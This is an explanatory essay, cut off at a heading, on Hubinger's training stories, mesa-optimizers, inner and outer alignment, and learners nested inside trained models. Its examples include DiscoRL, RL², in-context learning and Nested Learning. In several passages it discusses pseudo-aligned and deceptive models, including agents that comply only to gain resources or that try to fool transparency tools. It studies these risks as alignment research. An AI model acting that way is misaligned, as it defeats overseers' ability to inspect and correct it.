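# Training stories and nested learners: what an account of training must say about the learning that goes on inside a trained model

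## What is a training story, and what is a learner inside a learner?

A training story is an account of what a machine-learning model will be like after training and why training will produce that model rather than another. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, introduced the idea in a 2021 post as a way to judge whether a plan for building an AI system would yield a safe one. For a small model with one narrow job, the account is short. It gets longer when the trained model keeps learning by itself, runs its own search, or trains other models, because training has then produced something that can do a kind of training.

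### Training as a search

Engineers train a neural network without writing down the procedure it will follow once trained. They choose an architecture, which fixes how the network computes an output from an input but leaves open a very large number of adjustable values, the weights. They also choose a loss function, a score that is lower when the network's outputs are better. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

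Training is a search through possible settings of the weights, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built a vocabulary on that observation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options (plans, outputs, policies, weights) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and so is a route planner that compares routes by length. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who went through possible designs and picked this one. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap, because training optimized them for low error but they don't optimize anything themselves.

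The training process is the base optimizer, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective. Sometimes the trained network is itself an optimizer, for instance because it compares possible plans before acting. Hubinger and his co-authors call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by its mesa-objective. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The term refers to the whole network when the computation it performs is a search, not to a small agent inside it. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training found that scored well.

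"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an illustrative analogy, one that would not hold up to close scrutiny. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants carry out fixed rules that selection has tuned. Humans make plans, mostly for things other than spreading their genes, and some decide to have no children. In this analogy, natural selection is the base optimizer, reproductive fitness is the base objective, and the brain is a mesa-optimizer with its own objectives. The nesting can go further, since humans now train neural networks, which may themselves contain learners.

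Defining optimizers by their internal structure has drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and that researchers could see so little of a network's workings that they would struggle to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent and unsafe behaviour that worried them. One problem with defining optimizers by behaviour instead is that every object has a behavioural objective, the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has the objective of acting like a bottle cap. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Hubinger a better argument for focusing on behaviour, which was that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict than internal structure.

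Hubinger replied that two models, one running a search and the other applying a bundle of rules of thumb, can behave identically throughout training and then differently on new inputs. Inductive bias, a training process's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, determines which one training produces. Because the two models behave the same on the training data, this bias can only act on their internal differences. The reply is an argument for caring about mechanisms of any kind, so it applies even for someone who doubts that search is the right thing to worry about.

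### The maze with red doors

The 2019 paper gives a toy example of two objectives that training cannot distinguish. A developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for good results. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, and a rule that instead gives 1 for reaching something red would produce exactly the same rewards. The developer then puts the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red.

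Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors that are all red, and then encounters a blue door and some red objects. If it learned to seek doors, it walks to the blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call this agent robustly aligned, because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in new settings as well as old ones. If it learned to seek red things, it walks just as skilfully to the red objects. This agent is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data. A developer who thinks of colour can repaint some of the training doors, but that doesn't address any other feature the doors had in common.

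On the podcast, Hubinger told the story with small mazes and a green arrow at the end of each. After training, the mazes are larger and the arrow is at a random place in the middle. The agent may then fail in two ways. It may be unable to solve larger mazes at all, which looks like incompetence and is easy to spot. Or it may navigate them well but go to the arrow instead of the end. The vocabulary exists to describe this second failure, in which the agent's abilities carry over to the new setting but its objective does not.

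Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the developers intend. If the developers wanted the agent in the maze to leave the building, but rewarded it for reaching any door, including a cupboard door, outer alignment would fail. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The agent that goes to red objects fails at inner alignment, regardless of what the developers intended.

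### Learning on request and learning as a by-product

In meta-learning, developers deliberately train a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one, and the training rewards that ability. In mesa-optimization, search can arise without developers aiming for it, because it helps the model with some other task they set.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the by-product case with a single long maze. A network could store every turn of the solution, but a general routine for finding paths takes less space than a long list of turns. A training process that favours compact solutions might therefore produce the routine, and the network could then solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. Tic-tac-toe, by contrast, has a short set of rules for perfect play, so a search would offer no advantage. Hubinger and colleagues use "unintended optimization" for the worry that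 a powerful search could appear in a system whose programmers never meant to build one.

The line between the two cases blurs in practice. In 2016 two groups, one led by Jane Wang and the other by Yan Duan, trained networks by reinforcement learning on varied tasks and claimed that the networks had come to run a learning procedure of their own. Wang's group argued that the network had to be learning internally because it coped with extremely varied environments without being retrained for each. The developers wanted the networks to learn, but they did not write or choose the learning algorithm, which gradient descent found. Hubinger and his co-authors judged this the existing research that came closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

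An inner learner is any process inside a trained model, or run by one, that improves its own behaviour from data. The term is broader than "mesa-optimizer" because it requires neither an explicit search nor an objective represented inside the system. In-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, counts whether or not the process amounts to optimization. An AI agent that collects data and trains a smaller network on it is also running an inner learner, in this case an ordinary training process.

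### The four parts, and a cat classifier

Before he proposed training stories, Hubinger assessed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI for their outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness with other approaches. These criteria are useful for finding open problems, but some proposals never aim at a model that optimizes anything, so they have no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. The training story is a more general form. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) restates it as two components, each with two parts. The training goal is a mechanistic description of what the model should be doing, and the training rationale is an explanation of how and why the training process will produce a model that does it.

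According to readers' summaries of his post, Hubinger's running example is a network that takes a picture and outputs whether it shows a cat. The specification is the part of the goal that describes the algorithm. In this example, the network should classify cats by the sort of visual rules of thumb that people use: pointed ears, whiskers and the outline of the body, combined in some way. "Labels cats correctly" would not work as a specification, because it describes what the network achieves but not how.

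Desirability is the reason a model with that algorithm would be safe and do its job. Rules of thumb about ears and whiskers have no aims beyond the picture and contain no planner that might take extreme steps. They also work, because people recognise cats that way.

The next part of the story is the constraints, which are the conditions that any model produced by this training must satisfy. If the developers train until the loss reaches zero, the model must label every training picture correctly. Its algorithm must also be one that the chosen architecture can compute. The story has to show that the intended algorithm meets both constraints.

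Many models meet the constraints, including a network that has memorised the training set, one that detects fur texture and ignores shape, and, in principle, an agent that labels the pictures correctly because it values classifying cats for its own sake. Nudges are the considerations that favour the intended model among these. For the cat classifier, the nudge is inductive bias, because the developers expect human-like rules to be the simplest ones that fit the data.

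Such expectations can go wrong. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger describes training a model to separate two classes of object that differ in both shape and colour, and then showing it the same shapes with the colours swapped. Either feature would have worked equally well in training, but the model classifies the swapped objects by colour every time.

The nudge for the cat classifier, that networks will learn human-like rules, is also in doubt. Experiments can test this claim, and a line of research that Geirhos and colleagues began in 2018 reported that image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The question is still open. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a test on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a car with the surface of a keyboard. Standard vision models mostly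 went by texture, while models trained with language guidance shifted towards shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that such tests force a choice between conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition, rely mainly on local shape.

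Neither result makes the story true as told. Local shape is closer to ears and whiskers than texture is, but relying on it is still not human-like. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AI vision systems also organise the visual world differently from people in other ways. For example, a system that can name hundreds of car models may still miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common. These differences matter little for safety, because a network that recognises cats by their fur is still not an agent with plans. The phrase "human-like" was false, or at best half true, but the classifier's safety depended on the absence of a planner, which the specification only implied.

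### The universal claim

Desirability is a stronger claim than it may seem, because it covers every model that meets the specification, not only the one the developers have in mind. Let S be the set of models that meet the specification and C the set that satisfy the constraints. Desirability then means that every model in S is safe and useful. The claim about the constraints is that training ends in C, and the claim about the nudges is that it ends in the part of C that lies inside S.

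A loose specification makes S large, so training will probably produce a member of it, but someone then has to vouch for every member of a large and mixed set. In the extreme case, "any network that labels the training pictures correctly", training is certain to hit the target, but the set includes the agent that values classifying cats. A specification that fixed every weight would be simple to vouch for, but nobody could give a reason why training should produce exactly that network. According to the summaries of his post, Hubinger looked for goals that are natural for the training process given its inductive biases, that correspond to things researchers know how to look for inside a model, and that break down into pieces they can check one at a time. He thought these properties, rather than generality or detail as such, make a specification workable.

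The universal claim can also cover inner learners. The description "classifies cats by human-like rules of thumb" doesn't specify whether the rules stay fixed. A network that uses such rules and also revises them as it sees more pictures fits the description, so it belongs to S. Anyone who asserts desirability is therefore claiming that this network is desirable too, perhaps without having thought of it.

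### Four tests of a story

A training story can have all four parts and still not be good. Hubinger evaluates stories about advanced AI by asking one question about alignment and one about competitiveness, for both the goal and the rationale.

| | Alignment | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Would every model that meets the goal be good for the world? | Would such a model be capable enough that other systems do not make it obsolete? |
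| Training rationale | Would this training really produce a model that meets the goal? | Can developers afford this training, compared with the alternatives? |

The alignment test for the goal checks the universal claim. The competitiveness tests are included because a safe model protects no one if nobody builds it or if others overtake it within months. How much they matter depends on circumstances. *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking*, a set of notes by a reader of Hubinger's post, says that a developer with a large lead can use a more expensive training process, and that labs that cooperate can accept a less powerful model. On this reading, part of the work of AI governance is to make failures of competitiveness less harmful.

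*Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts OpenAI's plan at the time into the four parts. The plan was to build a language model that would do alignment research. The specification is a model that works as an alignment researcher and pursues no goals. The desirability claim is that such a model is safe because it can do only this one job. The constraints come from a training signal that OpenAI hoped to make "scalable and aligned" by using models to help human evaluators. The nudges come from the narrowness of the job, with help from weaker assistants.

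The post criticizes the goal on alignment because the plan doesn't specify what algorithm the assistant would run. The plan describes only the intended behaviour, which many kinds of model could produce. This also weakens the rationale, because it is hard to argue that training will favour an algorithm that hasn't been specified. The post also doubts that a system able to advance alignment research would be narrow in any useful sense. Its concern about competitiveness is that a lab able to build a good research assistant may be close to building something far more powerful, which would leave little time to use the assistant.

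The author concedes that the first criticism may be harsh. People want a research assistant because they cannot yet answer such questions themselves, and a weak assistant might be safe to use before anyone understands how it works. That is a fair defence of using a weak assistant, but it does not supply a training goal, and it needs a separate argument that the assistants stay safe as they grow stronger.

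In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the alignment test of the goal and "inner alignment" for the alignment test of the rationale, which can mislead readers who know the 2019 definitions. They acknowledge the change and explain that their intended model is a pure predictor, not a mesa-optimizer, so the original terms do not strictly apply. The two usages differ when a trained model runs a learner of its own. A story could pass the rationale test because training yields exactly the model the story describes, while that model goes on to run a learner whose objective nobody described.

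That possibility raises two questions about a training story for a model that learns. Must the story state an intended goal for each learner inside the model, and for any learners those produce, or is it enough to describe the final model? And how could the story rule out inner learners that nobody wanted?

There are three possible views of what a training story must say about nested learners. On the final-model view, a story need only describe the finished model, since that description covers any learner inside it. On the every-level view, a story must state an intended goal for each nested learner. On the permitted-class view, a story need only limit which kinds of inner learner may arise, and can leave their goals open.

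## Which inner learners does a story have to account for?

How much a training story must say about inner learners depends first on what counts as one. Cases differ in whether the developers intended the model to contain or run a learner, and in whether they wrote down the learner's objective or it arose through training.

| Inner learner | Did the developers intend it? | Where its objective comes from |
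|---|---|---|
| A planner that programmers build into the network | Yes | Programmers write part of it and training supplies the rest |
| An adapter that developers train for | Yes | Training |
| A search that training finds unasked | No | Training |
| A program that the model writes and runs | Sometimes | Text or code, from a person or from the model |

### Four kinds of inner learner

In 2019 the best programs for Go, chess and shogi used a search that programmers had coded by hand. Such a program tries out moves, replies and further replies, and picks the move that leads to the best positions. Programmers can define winning from the rules of the game, but they have no formula for how promising a half-finished game is, so a trained network estimates that. Hubinger and colleagues also use the example of TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose programmers designed it to search a tree of possible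 futures inside a representation of the environment that it learned in training. So even when developers build a planner on purpose, they may know its procedure well but its objective only in part.

A planner like this is a borderline case of an inner learner. If it keeps nothing from one move to the next, its only data is the current position, and the improvement lasts for one decision. A training story should still account for it, because a search with the wrong objective can do harm even without memory.

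The networks that Wang's and Duan's groups trained in 2016 are the standard example of an adapter that developers train for. In RL², the method from Duan's group, the network receives its last action and reward along with each new observation, and it keeps its memory through several attempts at the same task. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slowly across many tasks, but within one task the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The developers intended the network to adapt within a task, but the rule it uses to do so came from training.

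Developers can apply their training objective more directly to the part of a model that adapts. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes an agent with a separate component that summarises what the agent has seen so far. The researchers train this component to support predictions of the future and prevent the reward signal from altering it. This makes the component's role clearer, but prediction is only the criterion for training it. The training process still finds the method the component uses to handle a new situation.

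An unintended search would be a planner that training produced without anyone building it in or asking for it. DQN, a standard game-playing agent, uses a single network to estimate the value of each possible move and does no search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that if anyone could train such an agent to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They also noted that networks with memory can learn optimization algorithms, so training might produce even the planning steps that programmers build in by hand today. They offered this as a hypothesis and deliberately gave theoretical reasons but no observed cases, since they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers have since looked for searches inside trained networks.

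Of the four, a program that a model writes and runs has the objective that is easiest to read. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on generating tasks in which AI systems discover machine-learning algorithms, includes prompts that direct a model to develop a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one of them, the stated goal is to "maximize performance across ALL tasks", which covers the games Breakout and Freeway and a hidden set of others. An automatic system for improving prompts produced this wording, so a person did not necessarily write it. The algorithm that the model works on has its own loss function in the code, and the game-playing agent that the algorithm trains may end up with an objective that appears in neither the prompt nor the code. A model may also start such a program when nobody asked for one.

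### A table, a guesser and a rule without a goal

A trained model that is just a table with one fixed output for each input cannot be a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues observed, because it does no search. It is not an inner learner either, as long as its entries stay the same.

The definition of an inner learner is useful for finding candidates, but it is too broad to decide which of them a training story should mention. Consider a table with two lines for choosing between two slot machines: if the last pull paid, use the same machine again; if it did not, switch. Suppose one machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%. The first pull, made at random, pays half the time. From the second pull on, the rule picks the better machine 80% of the time, so its pulls pay 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The table never changes, contains no search and represents no objective,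 yet its behaviour improves with data. It is therefore an inner learner by the definition, though no sensible training story would include it.

A language model that infers a task from examples more clearly counts as an inner learner. Given "sea, mer; dog, chien; house," it continues with the French for house, which it would be much less likely to do without the first two pairs. The model may be recognising a task it met many times in training, or it may be running some general procedure that fits a pattern to the examples. Both count as learning from the input. On a task unlike anything in the training data, recognition would fail, but a general procedure might still work. In either case the effect ends with the conversation, unless something saves the result and feeds it back in.

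The hardest case is a learned update rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a human expert writes the formula that turns experience into changes to the agent's weights. DQN's formula, for instance, moves the agent's estimate of future reward towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025) replaces the human-written formula with a neural network, the meta-network.

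An agent plays a game and produces two kinds of output: probabilities for its next action, and a set of extra predictions to which the designers assigned no meaning. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. Gradient descent moves the agent towards these targets. At the start the meta-network is random, so the targets are useless. The researchers use it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment, measure how well they do, and change the meta-network in the way that would have made them do better. They repeat this until the agents learn well from the targets. They trained one version of the meta-network on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. Then they stopped changing the meta-network and used it to train new agents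 on games that had not been used to develop it.

At that point the rule stops improving, but the agents it trains continue to improve. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested the released rule with several agents at once. They point out that freezing the rule's parameters does not freeze the agent's policy, its store of past experience or the rule's own running memory. So the inner learner here is an agent together with the rule that updates it. Hubinger and colleagues would not have called the rule a mesa-optimizer in the sense that concerned them, because the researchers gave it the task of optimizing.

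It is hard to say what the rule's goal is. The researchers selected the rule for how much reward its agents earned, so reward is the base objective. But the finished rule receives rewards as one of its inputs, and nothing in the description of how it works has it compare possible targets by how much reward they would bring. The targets don't seem to be the goal either, since each one only specifies what one agent should output at one moment, and half of them concern predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. Oh and his co-authors later found that these predictions correlated with coming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be, but that correlation doesn't give the rule an aim.

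Examining the agents that the rule produces may not reveal the goal, because the rule does not determine them. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the DiscoRL code to train a new rule from scratch on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Under the untrained rule, agents played no better than chance. After training, the rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on three groups of these games. It did worse on six games that people had designed, staying below DQN on all of them. On Space Invaders, three of five agents under the same frozen rule scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. Agents under the untrained rule had averaged 150. This was a single small run by one researcher. It shows that agents trained under the same rule can differ widely in skill, but not that they had different aims.

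A simpler output does not make a learned update rule easier for a training story to explain. The rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), for agents that play repeated two-choice games, returns one number for each situation, which is how far to shift the odds between the two actions. The number's effect is clear, but it contains no goal. Learned rules of this kind are not new. The system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) learned both what to predict and how to learn from its predictions, and it found its own alternative to the usual estimate of future reward. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of finding such rules on interpretability as well as performance and resource use. If a rule were readable, a training story could at least state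 its procedure exactly. Otherwise, the story can give only the criterion that selected the rule, its inputs and its outputs.

### Nested Learning and the objective of a level

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google, proposes a framework that gives every learner in a system an objective by construction. It represents a model and its training as a set of optimization problems that run at different speeds. The unit of time is one update on one data point, and a component's frequency is the number of times it updates per unit. Components with the same frequency generally form a level, with the slowest at the top. In an ordinary Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the speeds are at two extremes. The attention blocks, which relate each word to the others in the input, adjust to every new context, while the remaining blocks stay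 fixed after training.

Each problem at each level has an objective, a context (the data it learns from) and a set of permitted parameters. In most of the paper, the context is a collection of keys and values, where a key works like a label and a value like the content stored under it. The objective then measures how well the level maps keys to values.

Linear attention, a variant of the usual mechanism that needs less computation, is an example. It keeps a grid of numbers M, and for each new word with key k and value v it replaces M with M + vkᵀ. Storing a word this way is the same operation as one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the objective −⟨Mk, v⟩, which is low when the grid's output for k points in the same direction as v. The gradient of that objective with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so the step adds exactly vkᵀ. Meanwhile, ordinary training works at a slower level, adjusting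 the weights that turn words into keys and values.

The framework includes learners that few people would recognize as such. One is momentum, a running record of past gradients that many training procedures use to smooth the next step. Behrouz and colleagues treat this record as a fast inner level, so even a one-layer network trained with momentum has two levels during training. They also compare two almost identical Transformer blocks. Both multiply their input by a weight matrix, but one block's matrix is fixed after training and the other's changes with every word. The formula for the output alone doesn't show that the second block learns while the model is in use.

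Designers know a level's objective exactly, unlike a mesa-objective that training found, but it isn't the kind of goal a safety argument needs. Accuracy of recall has the same formula in a model that drafts wills and in one that drafts phishing emails. The models differ in what the slower level has learned to store and in how the rest of the network uses it, and the inner objective specifies neither. In linear attention, the objective isn't even present in the computation. The model just adds vkᵀ, and the objective is a mathematical redescription of that update, much like the bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Some variants do calculate the error between the stored answer and v and then correct it, but their objective is still only about remembering.

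The Nested Learning framework could not reveal that a model had learned to search without anyone intending it, because the framework's levels follow from the architecture and the training algorithm. Two Transformers of the same design, trained with the same algorithm, have the same list of levels even if only one has learned to plan. Nested Learning is better for listing the parts of a model that change in use and how quickly they change. Even this gets harder when a model learns its own update algorithm, as one built by Behrouz and colleagues does.

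### The whole network, not a resident

The word "levels" also suggests a stack of separate agents. Hubinger and colleagues warned against that picture when they reserved the term "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network. They wanted to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons" because it came from discussions of human evolution and made a mesa-optimizer sound like a person. They also had in mind a base optimizer that is a plain algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper.

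The warning matters for training stories because, if the whole network is the mesa-optimizer, its search and its objective are part of the algorithm that the specification is supposed to describe. Developers then don't need a second story, but a specification that leaves out the objective of a searching network is incomplete. A separate program, or an agent that a DiscoRL rule trains, is a distinct system with its own code or weights, so someone can describe the model correctly without describing that system.

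"The whole network" is a naming convention, though. A large language model may search on some inputs and recite on others, and the 2019 definition doesn't guarantee that one objective governs everything it does. It is safest to use "level" for a process that changes something at a certain speed, without assuming how it relates to the other processes. Behrouz and colleagues similarly note that their levels describe a procedure, not a hierarchy of problems.

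### When an inner learner needs a mention

A training story claims that every model fitting its specification is desirable, which suggests a test for whether the story has to mention a particular inner learner. The test compares two models that both fit the specification, differ only in that learner, and get the same experience. If one could stay safe and useful while the other does not, the story has to mention the learner. If every version the specification allows would turn out acceptably, the story can leave the learner out.

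A training story can leave out the slot-machine rule if the model only chooses between those two machines. It does have to mention the learning inside a cat classifier that keeps revising its rules. One version might adjust to dim photographs, and another might treat whatever users click on as a cat until it labels dogs and cushions as cats, yet both fit the specification. The training goal can normally leave out momentum, because developers discard the momentum record when training ends. Momentum can still matter to the training rationale, since it affects which model training finds. If a system never stops training, the record stays and belongs in the goal as well.

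The training story for a language model that can run code almost always has to mention the programs the model may train, because the description "a helpful assistant" fits models that would train very different things. If a model only infers tasks from its prompt, whether the story has to cover that learning depends on how much a prompt can change the model's behaviour.

The weakness of this test is that somebody must first think of the two models, and an unintended search is one that nobody has thought of. To find candidates, it helps to ask what in the system changes after training, what the system can run, and what it keeps from one use to the next. These questions will not find a planner that does all its work within a single answer and keeps nothing afterwards.

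A story can also mention an inner learner briefly. For the cat classifier, it may be enough to add that the rules stay fixed after training. This excludes the drifting version without stating a goal for it, but the developers must then make sure nothing in the finished system updates the rules.

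## Is it enough to describe the final model?

A training goal describes the finished model, so the final-model view looks like the natural reading of Hubinger's framework. It also fits the reason he gave for moving from the older vocabulary to training stories, in an online discussion about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### What is GPT-3's base objective?

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that the trained model could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without the usual further training on each task.

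The discussion began with someone trying to picture an inner alignment failure in this model. GPT-3 would have to be a mesa-optimizer, and it would have to do worse by the base objective in use than it did in training. The questioner got stuck on that comparison, because the training score covers only the training text. For N words of training data, the score is the average

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the text before wᵢ)

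where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word that the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a word it expected with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69. A prompt that a user types years later is not in the sum and has no score. If the base objective is exactly this formula, GPT-3 cannot do badly on a new prompt, and inner misalignment is impossible by definition.

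To avoid that result, someone has to extend the objective beyond the training data. There are several ways to do this, and they give different answers on an unusual prompt, such as the opening of a news article dated 2030.

| Reading of the base objective | What it asks for on the 2030 article |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | The words that really follow in that article |
| Predict the next word, assuming typical internet text from 2019 | What someone in 2019 would write in an imaginary article from 2030 |
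| Predict the next word, assuming a random draw from the training data | Nothing, since the article is not in the data |

The questioner thought the random draw from the training data was in one sense the best of these, because it is closest to what OpenAI did. But under that reading, new prompts have no score. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Its base objective is usually expected reward, but an agent gets no more reward once developers stop updating its weights, unless it can persuade them to start again.

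One participant saw no problem, arguing that GPT-3 received no training signal on text it never trained on, so people can only ask what signal it would have received. Another accepted that GPT-3 minimizes its prediction loss but added that it may also fit a description like "write coherent text", if someone can explain how the training data brings that about.

The ambiguity affects outer alignment too. In his post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. He explains that such a model has the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. With finite data, a model that memorised the answers would also have a perfect loss. As one critic pointed out, few people would call that model aligned, so no objective could pass.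 Infinite data rules out memorising, but the objective then has to score every prompt a model will ever meet, and someone still has to choose a reading. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* mentions the same difficulty for rewards, which may make no sense in circumstances very unlike training, but leaves it aside.

### Hubinger's answer

Hubinger replied that people should ask for GPT-3's training story instead of its base objective. They could then argue about whether the story's rationale gives good reason to expect the intended model rather than, for example, a deceptive one. It would no longer matter what technically counts as the base objective.

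The questioner took this as a proposal to drop the older terms. Hubinger said it was not, and that he still thought they were very good for the case they were made for, in which developers train a model to optimize a specified objective. In a passage he quoted from the 2021 post, concepts such as inner alignment remain part of training stories, as particular ways a story can go wrong.

The questioner found it odd that the terms fail on GPT-3, since its training method was so ordinary. Hubinger answered that the difficulty was what people want from the model, not how it was trained. Most people who are hopeful about language models don't want one that optimizes for predictive accuracy, and hope instead that it will generalize in some better way. An optimizer inside GPT-3 might end up with some aim other than predictive accuracy, but knowing this doesn't help if nobody wanted it to aim for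 predictive accuracy. The idea of unintended mesa-optimization still works, because researchers don't have to decide what a search should aim for before asking whether a model runs one that nobody planned.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* argues against dividing the problem this way, and against aligning an agent to a grading procedure at all. Its example is an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. The agent doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that the person overrates. The essay claims that plausible training stories can work without an objective that withstands this kind of search. If so, the same should hold for a learner inside the model, and a story could state an intended goal for it by describing how it should work, without giving it anything to maximize.

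Whoever writes a training goal for GPT-3 still has to choose between the readings by deciding how the model should treat the article from 2030. Under the older terms, people were trying to discover which objective OpenAI's training had already fixed, and there may be no such fact. In a training story, the developers instead choose the behaviour they want and then have to give reasons for expecting training to produce it.

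The questioner also tried to save the older terms by accepting that they are ambiguous. Researchers could list the reasonable readings of the base objective and argue that a mesa-optimizer might plausibly disagree with all of them. The ambiguity even helps against sceptics, who think that a model will by default aim at whatever it was trained for. They have to say whether that means predictive accuracy in general, accuracy on text like the training data, or reward, in which case the model would tamper with its reward signal. Whichever they pick, training could plausibly have produced a model that aims at one of the others. This is a good argument that inner misalignment deserves attention, but it is less useful to developers, who need to know which kind of model to aim for.

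### The worry about comforting stories

The questioner also objected that stories might make it easier for people to believe what they want to believe. A developer who uses the older terms has to admit that outer alignment is unsolved, because any philosopher can find differences between the programmed objective and human values. With training stories, the questioner expected many developers to offer sophisticated versions of "It just does what I meant it to do, no funny business." Another participant replied that alignment research always runs this risk, and that the word "story" at least makes the risk obvious to people who distrust narrative explanations in science. The questioner still suspected that stories would make things worse, but did not much trust that intuition and was willing to wait and see.

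On the final-model view, a description of the model covers every learner inside it. This offers little reassurance, because the same can be said of a description whose author never thought about inner learners.

Comparing training stories with Hubinger's earlier method gives some evidence that stories can also make gaps easier to see. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) evaluated each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness, which Hubinger at the time considered necessary parts of any story about building safe advanced AI.

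One of the eleven proposals combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools, which let people examine what a network is computing. Developers would train agents in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, roughly as human evolution is supposed to have done, and then check the result for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger could not settle whether the proposal was outer aligned, because that depends on which behaviour does best in the environment. Agents rewarded for following instructions might become open to correction, or they might follow instructions only to gain resources. They might also cooperate with each other but not with people. For inner alignment, he thought the checks could plausibly catch a model that had learned a proxy for the objective, so that developers could discard it and start again, but would probably not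 catch a model that was actively trying to fool the tools.

A 2022 distillation of Hubinger's post on training stories, which he did not vet, attempts a training story for this proposal and finds the goal underspecified. There are loose arguments that agents trained in a cooperative environment will behave cooperatively. But the distillation finds no account of an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust, and therefore no argument that training would favour such an algorithm over others that cooperate during training. It finds the same problem with STEM AI, a proposal to confine a model to scientific and technical subjects. The restriction may make the model less likely to learn about people it could deceive, but it doesn't specify what kind of model the developers want.

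Hubinger's 2020 evaluation had already found serious problems with the reinforcement learning proposal. The training story also showed that nobody had described how the intended agent would work internally, which is easy to miss when debating whether the agent's environment rewards the right things.

The change of method caused fewer problems for another proposal, imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model while answering questions. The distillation found that Hubinger's earlier evaluation carried over well, and that the story mainly made the intended model more concrete. The model would receive a question, some answers from other copies of itself, and new information. It would combine these with what it learned in training to form a picture of the world, in which patterns of activity inside the network represent its confidence in various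 beliefs, and it would answer from that picture.

This specification already contains an inner learner, because the model forms beliefs from what it reads. The distillation describes that process as one step in the algorithm and gives no training story for it.

### The final-model argument

The final-model view treats every inner learner in this way. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

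1. A model's behaviour depends on the algorithm that the finished model runs.
2. A full specification of that algorithm includes any learning it does.
3. So a training story needs no separate goals for inner learners.

Hubinger's definitions, as reported in a reader's notes on his 2021 post, fit this argument. He defines mesa-optimization as any case in which the final model performs optimization internally, and he singles out as especially worrying the case in which the training goal did not include that optimization. A training goal can therefore include internal search as one feature of the final model.

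The argument also suits learners that have no clear goal, such as the update rule in DiscoRL. A developer who follows the final-model view only has to describe the rule's procedure, while one who follows the every-level view has to come up with an aim for the rule or accept a description of its procedure instead.

### "Solves new tasks well"

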